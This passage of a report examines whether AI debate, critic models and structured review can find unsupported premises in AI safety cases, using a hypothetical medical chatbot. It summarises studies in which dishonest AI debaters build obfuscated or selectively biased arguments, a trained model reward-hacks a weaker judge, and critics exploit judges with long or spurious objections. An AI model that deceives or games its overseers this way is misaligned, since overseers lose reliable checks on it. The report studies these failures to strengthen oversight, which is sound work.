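Even this estimate is uncertain, because 10 dangerous answers are too few to measure the grader well. A grader that catches 2 of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The company could narrow the range by having experts label several hundred dangerous answers from its own chatbot.

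## Does debate between AIs expose unsupported premises?

A reviewer working alone may never ask how many dangerous answers the automatic grader missed in its validation study, but debate rewards a second AI for asking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge chooses the side that gave the most true and useful information. One side can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to look for mistakes in what the other says.

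Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who may have known nothing about passports at the start, now has to decide only whether that last statement is true.

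The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate between AIs, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test by experiment, and it may hold for some kinds of task but not others.

### A debate about the chatbot

Suppose one AI defends the medical chatbot's safety case and another attacks it. The defender splits the top claim into the case's three lower claims, and the opponent attacks the one about the filter because nothing supports it. If the defender cites the filter's design document, the opponent can ask which page reports how many dangerous answers got through in tests, and the defender can't name one. The judge can settle this without knowing pharmacology or reading any of the 2,000 test answers.

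The opponent will find it harder to bring up long conversations, because none of the three claims covers them. All three could be true of single questions even if the chatbot forgets a patient's kidney disease after forty messages. If the rules let the opponent attack only the defender's claims, it can't raise this problem. It has to challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion, for example by describing such a conversation and asking whether anyone has tested one.

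In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in 2020 in debates between people. A dishonest debater could make only true statements that together gave a false impression. The honest debater couldn't respond, because the rules required picking one statement to dispute. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better given everything both sides have said, which the honest debater can choose to argue about. In a safety debate, the extra question would let an opponent raise an omitted consideration.

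A debate also follows a single line of argument. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater that switches to a different argument loses, which keeps debates short enough for a person to judge. So if the opponent wins by challenging the filter claim, the debate ends before either side mentions the grader or long conversations. That win is enough to reject the safety case. But a company that wants to repair the case needs to know about every gap, so it would have to fix the filter claim, run another debate, and repeat the process.

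### What perfect play guarantees

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how short a debate can be. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose the defender says there are 80,000. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a million numbers. The defender has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, and the defender then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number remains for the judge to check.

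Irving and colleagues' general result uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a judge can do only calculations that take polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This judge can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof, by checking answers directly. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The researchers offer this as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all such problems.

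"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, which had to identify it. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them. A debate about a safety case needs similar protection against altered evidence, because a judge who can't tell whether a quoted test result is genuine can't reliably decide which debater is right.

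### Flaws that neither side can find

Perfect play requires the opponent to always know which half of the range is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters often didn't know where the error was. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

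Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. They doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, who can learn that factoring is hard, but the misleading physics arguments contained no similar clue.

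A debater doesn't need much skill to build an argument from false claims that the opponent fails to refute. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and then repeats the process with other sub-claims. Before long, the debater has probably collected several unrefuted false claims, which can support almost any conclusion.

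Suppose a safety argument has 400 steps and one of them is fatally wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. If the judge misses it, the argument looks the same as a sound one of the same length, because in both cases every checked step is fine, the defender says a mistake is unlikely, and the opponent says there probably is one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

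A bare claim is easier to spot than an obfuscated argument, because anyone who looks can see that the support is missing. But an AI author could easily replace the bare claim about the filter with a hundred supported steps, one of which is wrong. The gap would remain, and a debate would be much less likely to expose it. Debate is also less likely to expose a mistaken assumption shared by several pieces of evidence, since no single result looks wrong.

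*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. However, the defender must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Counting doubt against the author

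In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each sub-claim a probability. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither side can tell where the flaw is, the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable, and the estimator wins.

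In the chatbot case, the estimator might put the chance that the filter works at 40% because it has seen no test results. If the company has tested the filter, the prover can produce the results and show that 40% is too low. If not, the estimate stands and the top claim fails, so the estimator wins without knowing whether the filter works. This is close to what a safety regulator wants, because the author loses if nobody knows whether a premise is true.

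The protocol has two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover can always win if it can find a stable argument for the conclusion whose sub-claims it can solve. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims can't change the conclusion much. The second is that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable.

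Many safety arguments are not stable in this sense. Suppose a conclusion depends on 40 independent premises all being true. The chance that they all are is about 67% if each premise is 99% likely to be true, but only about 30% if each is 97% likely. Hardly anyone can reliably tell a 99% premise from a 97% one, so the protocol would reject the argument even if every premise were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

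An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this result with a simpler protocol. The defender splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise, the debate continues on a sub-claim that the opponent picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

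Their example is a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 90 papers and the defender says that 60 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 45 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 15 of the 60. The opponent doesn't need to know in advance which ones. A random pick from the 60 has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one, and at that rate ten independent picks would find at least one about 94% of the time. If checking each paper requires another random pick with the same odds, the minimum chance per attempt falls to 1 in 16.

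An argument that needs every premise to be true is the hardest kind to check by picking a premise at random. If one of 400 premises is false, a random pick finds it 1 time in 400. An argument is much easier to check if it has backup premises, so that its conclusion still holds when one fails. Google DeepMind's safety case claimed that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. If that is right, the safety case's conclusion can be false only if the model has both, so checking for one of them is enough.

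Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each individual question, while the estimator's applies only on average over many. This matters to a regulator deciding about one particular chatbot. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, consulting it only by asking questions.

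However, the theorem assumes that people can easily check whether correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the original question. A defender whose sub-claims fail this check loses. This check is often the hardest part of reviewing a safety argument, because a hidden premise or an omitted consideration can make a list of true claims insufficient. Either the judge accepts the list on trust, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, or the defender loses even if the chatbot is safe.

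### Selecting among true evidence

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still bias the judge's beliefs about a question that nobody debated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause.

Their mathematical version uses the 2023 protocol, in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities. The debater shifts each one slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. The opponent can't successfully challenge shifts this small, so the debater wins about as often as an unbiased one. Over many rounds, though, the shifts can reveal a lot about the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift across recent rounds as well as single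 errors. Smaller drifts can still go undetected, but a debater with a detectable drift then wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased one with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5.

The theorem measures how much information the transcript carries about the hidden fact, not how much it misleads anyone, and the study didn't involve real judges. The concern still seems reasonable for safety reviews, which are partly meant to decide what to fix. If an opponent proves that the chatbot is unsafe by citing only examples in which the filter failed, the company might buy a better filter and never look into long conversations.

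### Experiments with human judges

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. An ordinary safety case is a form of consultancy, because the regulator reads only one side's argument.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, citing sources over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancy sessions.

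Debate's advantage over a single consultant is partly due to the consultant arguing for the wrong answer about half the time. But those sessions also show that one-sided advocacy can talk judges out of the right answer. In 140 of them, the judge had started with the right answer, and only 49% of these judges still had it at the end.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions covered 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate but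 changed little after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's judgements in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion within groups did not improve accuracy further.

Debate clearly helped these judges, but their 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for approving a dangerous system, since a coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

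*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* comes closest to testing unsupported premises. In debates about detective stories with known culprits, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions were longer or contained more jargon, while others used fallacies, including begging the question, where an argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Across 369 participants, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

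Fallacies alone had an effect of 7.1 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and left the opponent's turns unchanged. The opponent never responded to the fallacy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debater would have exposed it. It does show that many judges won't notice a problem unaided, since only 30% could identify which side the researchers had altered. Among the participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to look for evidence might therefore help, although better judges may just have been more likely to focus on it.

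### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with less consistent results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The title overstates the contrast between people and AI models, because most of these models were already accurate before the debate and had little room to improve. They were also far more accurate than people after it. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they too started near 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but still didn't raise Claude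 Sonnet 4's.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of models on up to 976 coding problems or 120 puzzles. They also read a sample of transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see how often it had worked through the problem for itself:

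| Debater and judge | Gain in F1 over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

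In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Both pairs had both problems, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

Where debate did help, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Few of the methods for finding omissions in clinical notes improved detection with so little change in false alarms. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critic may be enough.

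Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this process will remove visible mistakes from safety research and leave the convincing ones. When the model debated an opponent, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

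The opponent also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit, set between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that short critiques can leave out useful detail. An opponent could name an untested filter in 50 words, but would struggle to explain why a validation study doesn't apply to another model's answers, even with 150.

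### Right answers and missing premises

These experiments measured whether the judge picked the right answer or accepted a correct solution, not how many unsupported premises the debate exposed. Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on the final answer, so a solution with a missing step could win if its answer was right. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal, but say they haven't tested this. A direct test would run debates on safety arguments, some with planted gaps, and count how many gaps the opponent named and how often it persuaded the judge to reject an intact argument.

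There are good reasons to expect debate to expose bare claims. The opponent can win easily by pointing to one, and a defender that expects this has a reason to get the filter tested beforehand. Debate also narrows the judge's task. AI reviewers did badly when asked whether anything was missing from a clinical note, but much better when asked about one specific fact. An opponent who says "nobody has tested long conversations" similarly gives the judge one specific claim to check.

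But the opponent still has to think of long conversations. Rewarding it for finding omissions gives it a reason to search but no additional knowledge. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may overlook the same things. Different models can too, as all five models did when they left connectedness out of their proofs. If neither debater mentions a hazard, the debate gives the judge no more reason to think of it than an ordinary review would.

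Objections to sound arguments may be an even bigger problem. In coding, a critic's counterexample can settle whether a solution works. In a safety debate, an opponent can always say that 2,000 test questions might not be enough, and the judge has to decide whether the objection matters. Kenton and colleagues mention another training experiment in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, even though the subject was mathematics.

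Debate is therefore most promising where the opponent can show the judge something decisive. For the filter, the opponent can point out that the safety case is missing a test result. For long conversations, it could show a transcript in which the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to the patient with kidney disease, but only if it has access to the chatbot as well as the safety case.

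## What helps AI reviewers find more gaps?

AI reviewers found more omissions in clinical notes when they first listed the facts the notes should contain, but they could take those facts from a transcript. For the medical chatbot's safety case, someone has to work out what the case should cover before a reviewer can check it for gaps.

### Where the list could come from

Safety engineers already have ways to produce such lists. One is HAZOP, a structured team brainstorming method from the 1960s. Another is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also looks for accidents caused by bad interactions between components that each work correctly. An engineer using STPA lists the losses to avoid and the actions that control the system. For each action, the engineer asks what happens if it is missing, is harmful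 in itself, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

In the chatbot case, one such action is the filter blocking an answer. The filter might let a dangerous answer through, block an urgent warning, act after the patient has read the answer, or stop checking after the first few messages. The last possibility prompts the reviewer to consider long conversations, which the safety case omits. Reviewers using STPA also check whether a human operator misunderstands the system. Checking whether the chatbot misunderstands the patient's situation could reveal that it no longer takes the patient's kidney disease into account.

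*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. It proposes using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to check what a safety case covers. In a pilot of STPA at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and these defects had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the link to the incidents was judged in hindsight, and the service was an ordinary one.

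AI models can do some of this work. In one analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Claude Opus 4.8 considered 156 combinations of a control action and a way it could go wrong. It linked all of them to a hazard and marked none as inapplicable, which suggests it wasn't very selective. Analyses by models from five vendors also differed more than threefold in thoroughness.

Templates and standard patterns of argument are more useful for finding hidden premises. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) mentions a framework by Yuan and Kelly that attaches questions to common forms of reasoning. For an argument based on a sample, a reviewer could ask whether the sample resembles the whole population. This would expose the chatbot case's assumption that the test questions resemble what patients ask. But a template can also cause a reviewer to miss whatever it omits.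 If it came from an AI safety case that ignored how the company trained the model, the reviewer might ignore this too.

Catalogues of known defeaters have a similar limit, since they contain only problems that someone has already thought of.

### Lists that models write for themselves

The easiest option is to have the reviewer write its own list of criteria. The prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) shows a model the task but not the answers it will judge, so the answers can't influence its criteria. The model sketches what a strong answer should cover, identifies likely failures, and writes four to seven criteria as questions. The experts who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case likewise recommended thinking about hazards before reading the developer's account of them.

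The lists of criteria that AI judges write are often poor. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. AI judges that wrote their own criteria picked the better answer about 58% of the time. Using criteria written by people raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Extra computing helped much less with criteria written by a model than with criteria written by people.

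Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at checking explicit requirements but miss implicit ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them. This is a serious weakness in a safety reviewer, because an argument's hidden premises are also unwritten.

Feedback from past reviews may help. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI-written criteria have fallen short of expert ones in comparisons so far. In essay scoring, though, criteria refined against human-scored answers matched detailed criteria written by people. A regulator could try refining criteria against old safety cases, if it had enough with known gaps.

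### Defeaters written by AI

A reviewer can also take each claim in turn and list reasons it might be false, called defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on two assurance cases. The case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by experts, and the case for a small drone's battery had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 of the 123.

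GPT-3.5 had particular trouble identifying defeaters about an assumption built into the claim. One collider claim relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. An expert asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 didn't identify this issue. The model was also given only one claim at a time, without the evidence, so it couldn't judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

When Gohar and Lutz kept asking for more defeaters to the battery claims, the model produced five plausible ones that the experts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging birds, which do attack drones. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, including some about budget constraints, but Gohar and Lutz don't report how many.

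Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for Viger's team, 75 about a car's cruise control and 97 about the collider. Two reviewers had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. They gave 0 if the explanation was absent or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

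One reviewer gave the top score for the "why" to 120 of the 172 defeaters and the other to 119, or about 70% each. They rated almost all the rest as generic. But they gave the same score to only 103 defeaters (60%), close to the roughly 57% expected by chance, so they hardly agreed on which explanations were good. The scores also don't show whether the doubts were justified, so the 70% is not the share of defeaters that pointed to a real gap.

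Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier to do the scoring. Its F1 was 0.84 on a test set consisting mostly of defeaters the reviewers had disagreed about, but that figure appears to count a score as right if it matches either reviewer. The classifier gave the top score in 169 of 184 cases. Judging by the published agreement figures, always giving the top score would have matched at least one reviewer about 93% of the time. Compared with one reviewer at a time, the classifier's F1 was only 0.43 to 0.69. It therefore doesn't reliably separate useful defeaters from noise.

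Many defeaters are too vague to check. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, identified 16 things that a good record of a defeater should include, and designed a card for recording the what, why, who, when, where and how. In their card for a drone's collision-avoidance system, glare or partial cloud can make the sensors disagree, so the system switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this delayed evasive action in two of eight test flights.

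An engineer can investigate a problem described in this much detail. Gohar and colleagues worked through two cards in the paper and published twelve more, but they haven't tested whether the cards help engineers find or fix more problems. A language model could also fill in every field for a problem that doesn't exist.

### Critics trained to find flaws

Training can make a model better at criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries. Most of the models' critiques pointed out missing information. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was inside a video game. People who saw eight AI critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who saw none.

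That increase could have come from people accepting bad objections, so the researchers also used summaries that their writers had deliberately made misleading. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without it. The writers considered about the same share of the readers' critiques valid (71% with help and 73% without). This is some of the best evidence that AI critics help people notice omissions, but it comes from a task where readers could check each critique against the original text.

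A critic also has to say what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five sets of expert-checked solutions and arguments. On some sets, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling flawed solutions from sound ones but much worse at identifying the error. Errors were especially hard to identify in explanations of computer code that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. Human experts identified the recorded error in 26% of these explanations, compared with 60% of those that reached the wrong verdict. Some of that difficulty may come from experts disagreeing about what the error is.

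Models sometimes find a flaw but don't report it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on requests for recommendations that contained faulty premises, and about 27% of the criticisms in the models' reasoning were missing from their final answers. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a small trained reviewer found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. The best prompted system found 21%, using a model about 50 times larger. Some of the errors the trained reviewer failed to report were in its log. People could recover some of these omissions by reading a reviewer's working notes as well as its report.

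Training can also teach a critic to invent flaws. If the reward depends only on the score, a critic that correctly gives a proof 0 earns full marks even if the error it reports doesn't exist. To prevent this, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's rating, so an analysis rated 0 earned nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement may be smaller, because the critic was trained to raise the second model's ratings.

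False alarms remain a problem for critics that search widely. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. *PaperJury* (2026) compares several systems for reviewing and revising papers. The system that generated as many issues as it could found 72% of the major issues on the experts' lists, but only 34% of the issues it raised matched one on those lists. Some of the unmatched issues may have been real problems that the experts missed.

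When OpenAI trained a code reviewer, it chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. It also reports that a model caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole codebase and run programs. This is a good reason to give a safety reviewer access to the evidence and the chatbot, as well as the argument.

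A safety reviewer should raise many doubts that a code reviewer would leave out, provided that engineers have time to read them, because a missed flaw can do much more harm. Suppose a comment has a 10% chance of being right, takes an hour to check, and wastes another hour if it is wrong. If catching a real flaw saves five hours of work, the comment loses 1.4 hours on average (0.5 − 1 − 0.9). If catching a real flaw prevents harm equivalent to 500 hours of work, the same comment saves about 48 hours on average.

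Specialised reviewers aren't always better than ordinary models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, 21 percentage points less than the best single language model. Another specialised system, Skepthical, did 30 points better than Stanford's. Litvak found that different models miss partly different errors, so combining reviewers may be a simpler improvement, though it also combines their false alarms.

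Most of these critics worked on tasks where someone could establish what was wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a way to train models to correct their mistakes under criticism without abandoning correct answers, but so far it covers only scientific questions with definite answers. In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of coding cases and endorsed a wrong solution more often. A counterexample can settle a disagreement like this about code. To train a critic the same way on safety arguments, a company would need many arguments whose gaps it already knew.

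### What the author could have to provide

Reviewers would have less to search for if authors had to disclose more. One rule could require them to link every premise to a source the reviewer can open, and to leave the link blank if there is no source. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* instructs its model to leave a citation blank rather than invent one. In the analysis by Claude Opus 4.8, 75.6% of the 156 safety constraints had a citation an outsider could check. The other 38 had no citation, so a reader could see immediately where support was missing.

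Authors should also mark claims that they haven't fully supported. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The chatbot's grader claim is addressed but not established, because the validation study covers the grader's accuracy but doesn't establish it for this chatbot. Each requirement in the ledger also has a standard of acceptance, so an author can't simply declare the available evidence sufficient. *FactReview* (2026) uses similar labels for claims in scientific papers, with separate ones for flawed, questioned and unverified claims.

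The author's third duty is to state what result would refute each premise. An author who writes "this claim is false if the grader misses more than 10% of this chatbot's dangerous answers" is very likely to notice that a study of another model's answers couldn't have produced that result. Defeater Cards has related fields for underlying assumptions, events that would trigger a problem, and remaining risks.

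Authors can exploit all of these rules. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author lists minor doubts and leaves out serious ones to make a case look robust. None of this work tested whether these rules help reviewers find more gaps in safety arguments.

### A full review of the chatbot's safety case

The company could combine these methods in six steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so the results below are predictions that assume each step works reasonably well.

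1. The AI author links every claim to a source or marks it as undeveloped, and a program rejects any claim with neither. This catches the bare claim that the filter stops the remaining dangerous answers. It doesn't catch the weak evidence for the grader, because the validation study exists and the link works.

2. The author states what would refute each claim, and an engineer approves the wording. This should expose the validation study as insufficient evidence. Without the engineer, the author might write that the grader claim is false if the grader agrees with experts on fewer than 95% of answers. A grader could pass that test with 99.2% agreement and still miss most of the dangerous answers.

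3. Before reading the safety case, several AI models and an engineer separately list the hazards and premises they expect to find. They use a description of the chatbot, the STPA questions and a catalogue of known defeaters. Their combined list will probably include long conversations and whether the test questions resemble patients' questions. It might not include a parent and child who share an account, so that the chatbot calculates the child's dose from the parent's weight.

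4. An AI reviewer looks for each item in the case, opens the evidence, and gives a separate verdict on each. It finds that the case needs the test questions to be realistic but never says so, which is a hidden premise. It also finds that the case omits long conversations. It could still miss a problem that the author mentions in the wrong place, such as the filter's failures on questions in Welsh, which appear only in an appendix.

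5. A second model checks the objections and merges duplicates. This reduces noise but finds no new gaps, and it could remove a good objection. At this stage there is no evidence that long conversations are dangerous, so a model that demanded proof would throw the objection out. It should reject only objections that the evidence contradicts, and pass the others to an engineer.

6. The company runs the tests that the remaining objections call for. It compares the test questions with real ones, has experts label several hundred of this chatbot's dangerous answers to check the grader, and measures how many of them the filter stops. It also runs long conversations in which the patient mentions kidney disease at the start. It doesn't test shared accounts, because nobody put them on the list.

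## What does it show when an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong?

Suppose the company repairs the medical chatbot's safety case, sends it back to an AI reviewer and gets no objections. The case still has a gap, because nobody has thought about parents and children who share an account. Even so, a clean review should make the company a little more confident. How much more depends on how often the reviewer catches real gaps, how often it objects when nothing is missing, and how many gaps the author tends to leave.

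### From one premise to ten

There are no good measurements of these rates for safety arguments. As an illustration, take the listing prompt from the study of clinical notes, which caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. Suppose a reviewer had the same rates for single premises, and that one premise in five was unsupported. Here is what would happen to 1,000 premises:

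| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 74 | 126 | 200 |
| Supported | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| All premises | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

About 60% of the flags are right (74 of 124). A premise that passes still has a 14% chance of being unsupported (126 of 876), down from 20% before the review.

Most safety arguments need several premises to be true at once. If an argument has ten independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, before the review. After all ten pass, that chance rises to about 21%. So roughly four in five arguments that get a clean review would still have at least one unsupported premise.

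A pass from this reviewer is weak evidence that a premise is supported, because the reviewer passes 63.1% of unsupported premises as well as 93.8% of supported ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a premise is unsupported by about 0.67 (63.1 / 93.8). A flag is much stronger evidence, since it multiplies those odds by about 6 (36.9 / 6.2).

A clean review would make it 90% likely that all ten premises are supported only if the reviewer caught about 96% of unsupported premises, assuming the same false-alarm rate. A more careful author would also help. If the author left only one premise in 100 unsupported, the chance that all ten were supported would be 90% before the review and 93% after a clean review. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the author's track record, which the company would have to establish separately.

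These numbers also cover only premises that the author wrote down. The shared account isn't one of them, so the reviewer has neither flagged nor approved it. A reviewer should therefore list what it checked, and the company should confirm the list against the reviewer's logs, since the list may be wrong. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older models reviewed scientific papers with the figures removed, and half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

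### Adding a second reviewer

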